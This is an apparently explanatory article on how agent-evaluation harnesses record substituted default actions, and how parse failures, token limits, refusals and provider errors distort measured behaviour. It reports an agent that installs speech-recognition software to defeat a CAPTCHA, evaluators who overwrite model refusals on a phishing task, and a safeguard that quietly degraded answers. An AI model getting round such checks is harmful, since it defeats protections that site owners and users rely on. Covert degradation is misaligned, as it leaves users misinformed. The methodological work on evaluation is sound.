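# Default actions supplied by the harness in evaluations of language-model agents

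## How a harness turns a model's text into a recorded action

A default action is one that testing software supplies when a language model fails to give one. Researchers often evaluate language models as agents by letting them play a game, trade in a simulated market or repair a program, and counting what they do. Such a test needs an action from the model at every step. Sometimes the model returns an empty reply, or one that the software cannot interpret, and many test programs then enter a fixed action such as "defect" or "do nothing" and carry on. If the results file lists that action like any other, anyone who analyses the file will mistake it for the model's choice. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had to withdraw findings from the first release of their own study for this reason.

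### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. As Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, before a model can open a file or play a move, someone has to write a program that sends it a request, interprets the reply, performs the action and feeds the result back, repeating these steps until the task ends. This program is the *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a language-model agent as the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness, where the harness controls what input the model receives, how its actions take effect and when the run stops. Under this definition, running the same model in a different harness produces a different agent.

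"Harness" can also mean an evaluation suite, an older machine-learning usage that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two senses in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: an agent harness lets a model act, and an evaluation harness runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome. In a small game experiment one script can do both jobs, and default actions arise where it both acts on the model's output and records the result. "Harness" here covers both senses and means the program that prompts the model, reads its output, carries out actions and records results.

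The basic loop has changed little since *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described the agents tested at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The model writes an action, sometimes after writing out its thoughts. The harness parses and executes the action, appends the action and its outcome to the prompt, and calls the model again. One complete run of a task or game is an *episode*, and each point in it at which the harness requires an action from the model is a *decision*.

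### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is a simple game that helps illustrate the loop. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns none.

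A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. When the same players meet for many rounds, each can respond to what the other did earlier, and cooperation can become worthwhile. Researchers who give the repeated game to language models usually report a cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the model cooperated, and often treat it as a sign of the model's character.

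The game allows only cooperation or defection, so any default action the harness enters for a model that gives no answer counts as one or the other.

### One decision, step by step

The harness first assembles a prompt. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) prints the one it used for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round the model receives the rules, the payoffs above, a line describing its persona, the history of earlier rounds and the opponent's latest message. The prompt ends with an instruction to write a line starting with "ACTION:" followed by exactly one word, Cooperate or Defect.

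The harness then calls the model. The *raw output* is whatever the model returns, before any processing. It may be the requested line, several paragraphs of reasoning with the line at the end, half a sentence, or an empty string.

Next a parser looks for an action in that text. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a system for planning with incomplete information, writes its parser as a function

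ψ : 𝒳\* → 𝒜 ∪ {⊥}

where 𝒳\* is the set of all possible texts, 𝒜 the set of permitted actions, and ⊥ a symbol for "no action found". The rule is strict. A reply that consists of a single "ACTION:" line with a name from the menu yields that action, and every other reply yields ⊥. Parsing and the validity check are thus one operation. Other harnesses can separate them, because a reply such as "ACTION: Negotiate" has the right form and still names no legal move.

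*Usable output* is raw output from which the harness can extract a permitted action. Whether a reply qualifies depends on the harness as well as the model. An exact-match parser would reject "I'll cooperate this time", even though a human reader would understand it. The code behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) is more lenient. It expects the reply to be in JSON, a structured data format, but trims stray text and repairs missing braces before rejecting it.

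If the parser finds no action in the model's reply, most harnesses prompt the model again. *Belief-State Engine* allows one more attempt, at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words. A usable second reply still comes from the model, though it is not its first answer.

When the attempts run out, the harness supplies a *default action* by rule. In the prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the harness enters DEFECT after one failed retry. The stated reason is that this avoids discarding the episode and keeps the set of actions fixed.

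The harness now updates the environment, which in this game means awarding points and extending the history. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use separate symbols for the model's output, *y*ₜ, and the executed action, *a*ₜ. Only the second enters their equation for the next state of the environment,

*e*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T*(· | *e*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

so a defection by rule has exactly the same consequences as a defection by choice. It also enters the next prompt. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* lists each past round in the form "You chose ...", followed by the move. A harness that combined this wording with a default rule would inform the model that it had chosen a move it never made.

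Last, the harness writes a row to the results file. The action in that row is the *recorded action*, whoever chose it.

### A defection in the results file

In an invented episode of five rounds, the opponent is a fixed program that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the model's previous move. The harness allows one retry and then enters "defect" as the model's move.

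| Round | Raw output | Recorded action | Opponent | Points (model, opponent) | Who produced the model's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ACTION: Cooperate" | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | model |
| 2 | "ACTION: Cooperate" | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | model |
| 3 | empty, and empty again on retry | defect | cooperate | 5, 0 | default rule |
| 4 | "ACTION: Cooperate" | cooperate | defect | 0, 5 | model |
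| 5 | "ACTION: Cooperate" | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | model |

Suppose that the results file keeps only the round number, the two moves and the points. The model cooperated every time it answered, and the defection in round 3 was the harness's default action. A researcher who reads only the file would see what looks like a strategy, in which the player exploited a cooperative partner in round 3 for 5 points, accepted retaliation in round 4 and then returned to mutual cooperation. The default action also changed the circumstances of a later decision that the model did make, because the partner did retaliate and the history shown to the model in round 4 included the defection.

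The *default share* is the number of default actions divided by the number of all decisions, for a given model and experimental condition. In this episode it is one in five, or 20 percent. The *as-recorded rate* of a behaviour is its frequency when default actions count as choices, so the as-recorded cooperation rate is four in five, or 80 percent. The *valid-only rate* is the behaviour's frequency among the decisions the model itself made, which here is four in four, or 100 percent. If the default had been "cooperate", both rates would have been 100 percent, and only the default share would have shown that a decision was missing.

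A published cooperation rate can be an as-recorded rate even if the paper doesn't call it one. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* defines its rate as the number of cooperative rounds divided by ten, the number of rounds in the game, and describes each round's entry as the action "chosen" by the agent. Under the paper's fallback rule, however, the harness may have supplied some of those actions.

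To compute a valid-only rate, an analyst has to know which decisions to keep. Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a *validity mask*, which labels each decision by whether the recorded action can be recovered from the raw output. The mask excludes empty outputs, truncated replies whose recorded action the harness had overwritten, and complete replies that the parser misread, so it can exclude more decisions than the default rule produced.

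### Where the author of an action goes missing

Every such harness briefly holds the information that a default rule produced an action, but it can lose that information at several later points, the earliest being the parser. If the parser returns ⊥ when it fails, the rest of the program can detect the failure, but if it returns "defect", the program cannot distinguish that default from a move the model chose. In the harness that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, the parsers silently replaced empty answers with fixed actions, and the outcome records did not distinguish those actions from the models' choices.

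A record can also note that an action was a default, but in a place where few people will look. After ten failed attempts, the code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* enters the choice "GREEN" and puts an error message in the field for the model's reasoning. Anyone who reads that field can tell that the model didn't make the choice, but a script that loads only the column of choices will count it as another GREEN. The fallback didn't affect the main experiments because the model never triggered it.

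A complete log helps readers only if the released data include it. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the harness recorded a defection after three unresolvable replies. They checked in each collection run that these fallbacks made up no more than 2 percent of decisions, but they kept per-decision records for only one of the six models. The released tables for the other five omit the actual fallback rates, and the team could not report whether these rates rose or fell with the size of the payoffs, the variable under study.

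These problems are not hard to avoid. When an action is invalid, *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests models on video games, sends the model an invalid-action message, executes a fallback such as standing still or moving north, and logs the event. *Belief-State Engine* reports its fallback rate among its main metrics. The most direct remedy is a *provenance label*, a field written at run time that records what produced each action.

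### Influence without substitution

Harnesses affect results in many ways unrelated to default actions. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The comparison counted only one run per task and cannot isolate which component of a harness made the difference, but a reversal of that size shows how much a score can depend on tools, feedback and time limits.

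In most of those runs the model still made its own moves. Li and colleagues propose labelling each important step by its initiator: the model on its own, the model after a message from the harness, or the harness on the model's behalf. In ten matched pairs of runs, they found that the model initiated 180 of 192 responses to a failure on its own.

In their strongest case of harness influence, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out, and in three different harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there. The third automatically sent a message, twice, telling the model to continue with the task. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and got through. The harness changed what the model did, but the model chose every step of the workaround. By contrast, in 55 OpenHands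 runs the agent never decided to stop. A rule in the harness cut the runs off because the agent kept repeating an identical failing action. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had reissued an edit command without its required content.

Prompts, tools and memory change the conditions under which a model chooses, while a default action replaces the choice. Both matter for interpreting a score, but only default actions raise the question of how much of the measured behaviour the model produced. A model still produces its own defections when a prompt steers it heavily towards them, but if it returns an empty string and the harness records a defection by default, the model did not produce that defection.

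People can also replace the model's text. In the METR tests, human overseers sometimes replaced a refusal such as "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence announcing a plan to complete it, then let the model continue. In one run of a phishing task, they did this ten times, for about 6 percent of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to learn what the agents could do, regardless of whether the agents were inclined to do it, and they disclosed the replacements. Without that disclosure, a reader of the transcript could not have known that the model had refused.

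## Why a model returns nothing the harness can use

A harness can receive an empty string because the model reached its token limit while still reasoning or because the server dropped the connection. It may enter the same default action in both cases, although a dropped connection has nothing to do with the model. Replies also fail when the parser cannot read them, the move breaks the rules of the game, or the model declines to choose. Each cause leaves different evidence in the logs if the harness kept the raw output.

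### Reasoning that uses up the limit

The program that calls a language model usually limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may return. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, often in a separate channel that the parser does not read. The limit usually covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses all of it, generation stops before the answer begins, and the harness receives an empty string even though the model may have written thousands of tokens.

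O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, measured how often this happened with Qwen3.8-27B. O'Hare put 117 questions to the model twice, once with extracts from a knowledge base in the prompt and once without, and allowed 1,536 tokens per reply. Of the 234 replies, 42 (18 percent) were empty because the reasoning had used up the limit. An earlier experiment at the same limit tried four versions of the extracts and lost 36 to 50 percent of replies, depending on the version. When O'Hare reran those questions with 4,096 tokens, and one retry at 8,192 for any empty reply, the losses fell to 1.8 to 5.4 percent. The model and questions were the same, so the low limit accounts for most of the missing answers.

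The number of tokens a model needs to answer depends on the model and the task. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99 percent of answers unchanged. But some models in the games of Pechon-Elkins and Chun returned empty answers at a limit of 1,024 tokens. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology diagnosis, allowed 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B reached that limit before answering in 34.7 percent of its responses and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in 23.0 percent, while no other model exceeded 5.7 percent.

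A higher token limit doesn't help a model whose reasoning is stuck in a loop. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that GPT-oss was particularly prone to reasoning loops with 8,192 tokens available. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, Mirothinker 1.5 30B reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens 13 percent of the time.

The best evidence of exhaustion is the stop reason, a field in the provider's response that records why generation ended. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which set models a graduate economics exam, treats the value "length" as a sign that the model hit the cap and left its response incomplete. The token count alone can mislead, since Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls in that study and still finished normally because its reasoning did not count against the cap. If the harness did not save the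 stop reason, the cause may be impossible to recover. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how models predict an opponent, lacked this field for some runs, so it does not treat every incomplete string as exhaustion.

### Malformed output

A model can also finish its reply but write it in a form the parser cannot use. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a pattern-matching parser failed to find the answer in replies to multiple-choice questions. The parser failed on 5.2 percent of Llama-3 3B's replies on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, and on 47.4 percent of its replies on the much harder MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-3 27B, the figures were 0 and 1.3 percent.

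Agents often have to act through a function call, so they can also fail by answering in the wrong form. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in conversation, the agent must submit its final answer by calling a function named "finish". If it writes the answer as plain text, the harness treats the text as a message to the user. GPT-OSS had the lowest success rate of nine agents, 55.2 percent, and *ToolTurns* attributes part of that to a failure to follow this protocol rather than to poor reasoning or tool use.

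Sometimes the parser is at fault. *STEMGym* (2026) had models steer a simulated electron microscope, and nearly all of GPT-5 mini's runs ended in parse failures even after retries. Some replies looked truncated but were complete, correct JSON that the harness had misread. The team repaired the parser and ran the model again, but the failure rate stayed near 100 percent because most of the remaining replies really were empty or cut off. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such failures in 150 episodes of the same test.

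Malformed output can be rare. In one set of 5,000 decisions in *Beyond Successful Play*, the harness repaired 24 of Qwen3.6's replies and recovered the model's own action every time.

### Illegal moves

Some replies parse correctly but name an illegal move, so the log contains a complete reply and a parsed action that is not in the list of legal actions. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, tested this with Ludo, a race game in which a player rolls a die and chooses which of up to four pieces to advance. Their prompt gave the rules and the position but did not list the legal moves, so each model had to work them out. The table shows the share of replies that were not legal moves, across eleven kinds of position.

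| Model | Average | Highest rate for any kind of position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39% | 68% |

Nearly all of Qwen-Plus's failures came in positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finishing square. Qwen-2.5-7B failed at least half the time in most kinds of position, but never when it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one. The failure rates count any output that was not a legal move, so they may include some malformed replies.

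Models make illegal moves even when the prompt lists the legal ones. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) supplied such lists and still counted 63 illegal moves per 100 turns of chess for Mistral 7B, about 3 for GPT-4o and none for o1-preview. The harness allowed repeated attempts and declared the game lost after ten illegal moves in a single turn. Mistral lost 96 percent of its chess games that way. Qwen2.5 72B made 27 illegal moves per 100 turns but lost only 7 percent of its games to them, because it usually corrected itself. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

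Yao and colleagues conclude that illegal moves become more common as games become more complex. Their figures support this for the models weakest at chess, but not for every model. Llama 3 70B made 41 illegal moves per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe, 26 in Connect Four and fewer than 5 in chess.

### Refusals

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) described to 21 models a person who either helped someone or declined to help, and asked for a one-word opinion of that person, "good" or "bad". The parser could not use a high share of the answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B. Claude replied that it could not judge "based solely on this limited information", and Phi-4 discussed various ethical perspectives without choosing. Llama 2 13B gave a verdict but often added a long explanation that contained both words, which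 the parser could not handle. Gemma 2 27B sometimes returned nothing, with no error.

Pires and colleagues attribute the answers from Claude and Phi-4 to the models' ethical guidelines. Claude's wording also fits a simpler explanation, that the prompt gave it too little information. Both models withheld judgement more often when the person had declined to help, which fits the ethical explanation. They also did so more often when the prompt didn't state the costs and benefits of helping, which fits a lack of information.

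Models can refuse identical prompts at very different rates. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models as graders, one model declined a quarter of the items about relevance and another declined none. A harness that counts refusals as parse failures would report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. A refusal may also come from a content filter instead of the model. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, the logs show that one group of answers scored zero because content filtering had blocked them.

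### Empty and off-topic replies in groups

When several models talk with each other, a reply can make sense in the conversation and still contain no action. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, asked six models to rate moral statements from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups that discussed each statement for four rounds. They used a language model to pick out invalid replies. Of the replies from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 24.9 percent were empty or irrelevant, and of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 23.9 percent were off topic or about the discussion itself. The other four models gave few invalid replies. Llama often wrote that the group had agreed on an answer and needed no further discussion. Such a reply would have a normal stop reason, so a person or another model has to read the text to find the problem.

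Judging by the sample sizes, the group setting seems to have caused much of the loss. On the original questions, Gemini working alone supplied all 1,080 ratings the design called for. In groups of six copies of Gemini, the final round should have produced 6,480 ratings, but the analysis contains 4,169, or 64 percent. Llama's share fell from 79 percent alone to 38 percent in groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied every rating in both settings. A failure rate measured on models working alone may therefore be far too low for the same models in a group.

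### Timeouts and provider errors

A slow model can exceed the harness's time limit for a reply without doing anything wrong. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) used a 60-second timeout for its original trials and 180 seconds for two of the replacements. In one of its tasks, 23 of 135 trials produced no usable observations, but the harness handled failed and unparsable requests alike, so timeouts may not explain all 23. O'Hare's model took a median of 66 to 172 seconds per answer, depending on the set of questions, so a 60-second timeout would have discarded more than half of its answers.

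The provider can also reject a request or return a response without the expected fields. Of six blank answers from Gemma 4 26B in *The LALA Benchmark*, two were empty responses and four were requests that failed because the answer field was missing. The harness tried three times on each of Claude Fable 5's six blanks and received no text, and the records don't explain why. Error messages are often too vague to identify the cause. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that one error record from a test on legal documents didn't show whether the connection had failed or the software had failed to decode the response.

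### Failures are not spread at random

The rate of unusable responses depends heavily on the model, so even a modest overall rate can do more than add noise. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's yes-or-no judgements, 7.09 percent of 84,088 responses could not be parsed. The rate was 28.4 percent for Qwen3 30B, 22.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

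A given model's failures also cluster on particular questions. Reasoning models in *Medmarks* tended to write more tokens on questions they got wrong, which brings them closer to the limit on the questions they find hard. O'Hare's 42 empty replies fell on 28 questions, so the model failed on 14 of them both with and without the extracts. If the failures had been independent of the question, about four such double failures would be expected. In a second run of *The LALA Benchmark* with reworded questions, one Ministral model failed on 23 questions in every version.

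The evidence on prompt length is weaker. O'Hare suggests that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer reasoning, but did not test this, and the four versions of the extracts each lost 20 to 28 of 56 replies, with no clear pattern. If the suggestion is right, repeated games are especially prone to failures late in an episode, because the history in the prompt grows with each round.

Failure rates can even vary with the condition that an experiment is designed to study. In *AMEL*, the rate of unparsable responses was associated with the polarity condition, one of the variables the experiment manipulated (χ² = 96.58, *p* < 10⁻²⁰). The association was slight, with a Cramér's V of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), but with so many responses even a slight association can produce a very small *p*-value. The differences between models are a far bigger problem in those data.

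Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything in the study, and *missing not at random* when it depends on the missing value itself. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of data missing completely at random, but its simulation of data missing not at random also includes questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. Rate limits may well occur at random, but refusals prompted by a question's content do not. *JudgeSense* says that its own missing verdicts are not random either.

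The distribution of failures matters more than their average rate. Suppose a harness had entered "bad" for every unusable answer in the study by Pires and colleagues. Claude and Phi-4 withheld judgement mainly on people who had declined to help, so the default would have made both models look harsher towards those people and changed little else, which would look like a moral attitude. Pires and colleagues instead left the invalid answers out. This avoids inventing judgements, but the resulting averages describe only the cases the models were willing to judge. A low average can also hide a single trial ruined by fallbacks. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, average fallback rates in one task were at most 3.18 percent per condition, but one trial reached 37.87 percent.

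### What a failure says about the model

An empty reply at the token limit reflects both the model and the settings. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes this precise. Let *T* be the number of tokens the model would need to finish a response and *C* the limit. The response is complete only if *T* ≤ *C*, and the chance of a correct answer within the limit is

P(correct and *T* ≤ *C*) = P(*T* ≤ *C*) × P(correct | *T* ≤ *C*)

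The model and the question determine *T*, while the person running the test chooses the limit, *C*. A reply that hits the limit shows only that *T* was greater than *C*, not what the model would have answered. The failure can still matter in practice, because users of a product that runs under the same limit will get the same empty replies. O'Hare treats the rate of empty first attempts as a warning sign for deployment.

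Illegal moves are more informative about the model, at least when the prompt states the rules and the position correctly. Refusals that don't come from an outside filter show what a model is willing to do, but little about its ability. Malformed replies show how well a model follows a format, but only once someone has ruled out a parser error. Dropped connections and rejected requests give no information about how the model would have played.

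When the logs don't show the cause, rerunning the failed decisions with one setting changed can often identify it. O'Hare's higher limit recovered most of the missing answers, which suggests that the original limit was the cause. The repaired parser in *STEMGym* recovered none of GPT-5 mini's episodes, which ruled out the parser as the main cause. The model, its token limit and the provider remained possible explanations.

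## What harnesses do when no usable output arrives

When a reply contains no permitted action, the harness can prompt the model again, end the episode, count the episode as a loss, leave the decision out of the data, or enter an action by rule. Researchers usually choose among these options before the first run, without knowing which models will fail or why.

### Asking again

A retry is the only response that can still produce a decision by the model itself. Sending the same prompt again works well when the failure happened by chance, such as a dropped connection. It helps much less when the model used its whole token limit on reasoning, because the second attempt will often end the same way unless the harness raises the limit, as O'Hare's did.

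The harness can also describe the error in the second prompt, which helps with illegal moves and malformed replies. But this gives the model information that models with a correct first answer don't get. A researcher testing how well models understand a game's rules would then partly be measuring how well they respond to correction.

Retrying a refusal is more contentious. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a setting for it. UK AISI's documentation page *ReAct Agent* explains that a request near the decision boundary of a content filter may succeed on another attempt. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, give the opposite advice for that model, which Anthropic released with strict safety filters. They warn that sending the same request to the same model triggers the same block because the offending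 content is still in the conversation. Both may be right about different filters. Where retries do work, the results show that the model complied, so a study of how often models refuse will underestimate the rate.

### Stopping, forfeiting or dropping the decision

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, publishes sample agents for its interactive games. The model has to return exactly one action name, such as ACTION3. According to the ARC Prize documentation, the reference code removes surrounding spaces and forwards the rest, so an empty string or an added comment raises an error and ends the game.

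If the harness stops the episode, it doesn't have to make up an action, but it loses the rest of the episode, and long episodes will often end early. If a model fails to produce usable output on 2 percent of its decisions, independently of one another, only about 36 percent of 50-decision episodes will reach the end. Because real failures cluster on hard questions, the episodes that finish may be the easier ones.

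In a game with several models, one player's failure would end the game for everyone if the harness had no default. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, had seven players, all language models in most runs, play the party game Werewolf. Two secret Werewolves kill other players at night, and the whole group votes each day to eliminate a suspect. Before a vote, the harness prompted every player to assess each of the others separately, so a vote among six survivors took 30 assessments and six ballots, any of which could fail. Du and Zhang wrote a default rule for each phase so that the games could continue.

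A forfeit counts a failure as a loss. The harness in *SPIN-Bench* declared a forfeit after ten illegal moves in one turn of chess, which is defensible because knowing the legal moves is part of playing chess. A forfeit for a dropped connection would be much harder to justify. Forfeits also combine weak play and weak formatting in one score, so a reader can't tell which caused a loss.

Dropping a failed decision adds no false action to the data. This works when decisions don't affect one another, as in Pires and colleagues' study of moral judgements. In a repeated game, the harness must still supply a move because the opponent's score and next move depend on it, though an analyst can leave the failed decision out of the averages afterwards.

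### Retry rules that differ between models

A comparison is unfair if one model gets more attempts than another. This can easily happen when researchers run each model in its developer's own product, because these products have different retry policies and change from one release to the next. For this reason, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided such products in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 agent tasks. They ran 14 models with identical code and wrote no prompt or retry rule for any particular model.

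In the published results, the harness rejected 3.3 percent of tool calls across all 14 models because they did not fit the required format. The six lowest rates ranged from 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and included 1.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ye and colleagues use these rates to argue that their harness, which borrows ideas from Anthropic's Claude Code, does not favour Claude models. The rates support this, since four models from other companies had lower rejection rates than Claude Opus 4.6. But the same rule still affects some models more than others. With each of the 14 models weighted equally, the eight highest rates average about 4.7 percent, roughly three times the average of the other six.

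Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *UniACE* that moving existing benchmarks into one shared harness could change scores greatly. On a database test, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7 to 63.3 percent. Judging by the logs, most of the gain seems to have come from switching to structured tool calls, because the original parser often failed to read the text format used before. On a customer-service test, GPT-4o scored 61.2 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0 percent in the original harness, but in the shared one GPT-4o scored 28.7 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7 percent. Both models are old. The shared harness also changed prompts and tools as well as error handling, so the retry rule alone can't explain the reversal.

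### Six kinds of default action

If the harness has to enter an action itself, its designer must choose a default. Every default resembles some kind of behaviour, although designers often look for a neutral one.

| Default action | Example | What the results will overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | "Defect" after one failed retry in the prisoner's dilemma | The chosen action |
| Doing nothing | Holding a position in the board game Diplomacy | Caution or passivity |
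| Random legal move | A random target at night in Werewolf | Exploration or inconsistency |
| Repeat of the last action | An option that ARC Prize suggests | Persistence |
| Scripted good move | A chess program's move (hypothetical) | Skill |
| Another model's answer | Claude Opus answers a request blocked on Claude Fable | Resemblance to the other model |

A fixed default action has the most predictable effect, because every failure adds to the count of that action. An unreliable model will look hostile if the harness enters "defect" and generous if it enters "cooperate".

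When a harness does nothing on a model's behalf, the inaction can look like the model's decision. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate, then simultaneously order each army or fleet to move, hold its position or support another unit. The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) retries when a model takes longer than 30 seconds, returns malformed output or gives an invalid order. If it still has no usable order, it enters a hold. During negotiations, it sends no message. In the paper's benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders, depending on the model.

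Duffy and colleagues also study holding as part of a model's play. They considered many of Mistral-Small's holds wasteful and tried three increasingly aggressive prompts, which cut its hold rate from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. Their main results do not separate holds the model ordered from holds the harness entered, so a prompt that only prevented formatting errors would also lower the hold rate and make the model look bolder. Invalid orders seem too rare to explain most of the 35-point fall, although timeouts and malformed replies could account for more of it.

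The same default can affect a measure of honesty. The team used language models to identify each model's promises and check them against its next orders, counting a failure to act as a broken promise. When a timeout makes a unit hold, the model is therefore scored as breaking a promise to help but keeping a promise not to attack. The four models in this analysis broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another unit or join an attack, and 10 to 49 percent of their promises of neutrality or non-aggression. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models were beginning to understand the strategic disadvantages of different promises. Default holds would produce the same pattern without any strategy, though at the reported error rates they could probably account for only a small part of it.

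In Werewolf, other players can also interpret inaction. When a player's statement failed, Du and Zhang's harness announced to the others that the player "said nothing", and when a vote failed, it entered an abstention. In one published game log, a player said nothing and another commented that the silence "could be a sign of guilt or fear". The log doesn't show whether a failed reply caused that silence, but its wording matches the harness's announcement. A formatting error could therefore get an innocent player voted out.

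At night, the same harness picked at random from the available targets. Random choices pull a model's results towards those of a player who guesses, which hurts a good model and may help a bad one. ARC Prize suggests a random valid action as one possible fallback for its games. These games come without instructions, so players have to learn the rules by trying things out. A random action therefore looks just like deliberate exploration, and it may reveal something useful.

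ARC Prize's other suggested fallback is to repeat the previous action. This makes a model look persistent, or stuck, and hides any intention to change course. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that failed to give a usable reply in the round when it meant to retaliate would appear forgiving. Du and Zhang applied a similar rule to beliefs. A player that failed to assess another player kept its earlier trust score for them. Du and Zhang used these scores to measure how much the group trusted its elected leader, so failed replies would make that trust look more stable than it was.

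ARC Prize also recommends that the harness search the reply for the first word that looks like an action before using any fallback. This recovers many genuine choices from wordy replies, but it would extract ACTION1 from "ACTION1 would lose, so I choose ACTION3". The documentation advises saving the bad reply in the field for the model's reasoning to help anyone watching the replay.

A harness could ask a conventional chess program for a good move whenever the model failed to supply a usable one. This would keep the play at a sensible level, which might suit a public demonstration or a study of the opponent. It would be a poor test of the model, however, because the program would choose more of the moves for a weak model that failed more often, and that model's score could rise as a result.

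### Another model's answer

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a prominent example of substitution by another model. Automated checks examine each request and any files and search results the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a blocked request may go to a less capable Claude Opus model. Opus 5 currently takes blocked requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models, and Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive cybersecurity. Neither answers requests that try to extract a Fable model's reasoning.

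In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback from Fable to Opus is on by default, and a notice shows the user which model answered. Researchers usually call the model through the API, where they get a refusal unless they have turned the fallback on themselves. If they have, the answer to a question they sent to Fable may come from Opus.

According to Bricken and colleagues, the response names the model that produced the final answer, and its usage record lists each attempt. They warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. After one block, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to Opus with no marker in the reply itself, so the usage record is the only reliable way to detect the switch. If a check interrupts Fable halfway through an answer, Opus continues from the partial text, and the finished answer contains text from both models.

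Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event, which evaluators had to find and match to the task, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. An earlier safeguard would have given them even less information. Fable's system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, stated that Fable would limit its effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that Anthropic apologised after protests and replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

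Evaluators had to choose how to score the substituted answers. Vals AI, a model-testing company, had Opus 4.8 handle any task that Fable refused, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). With Opus's help, Fable scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the company counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

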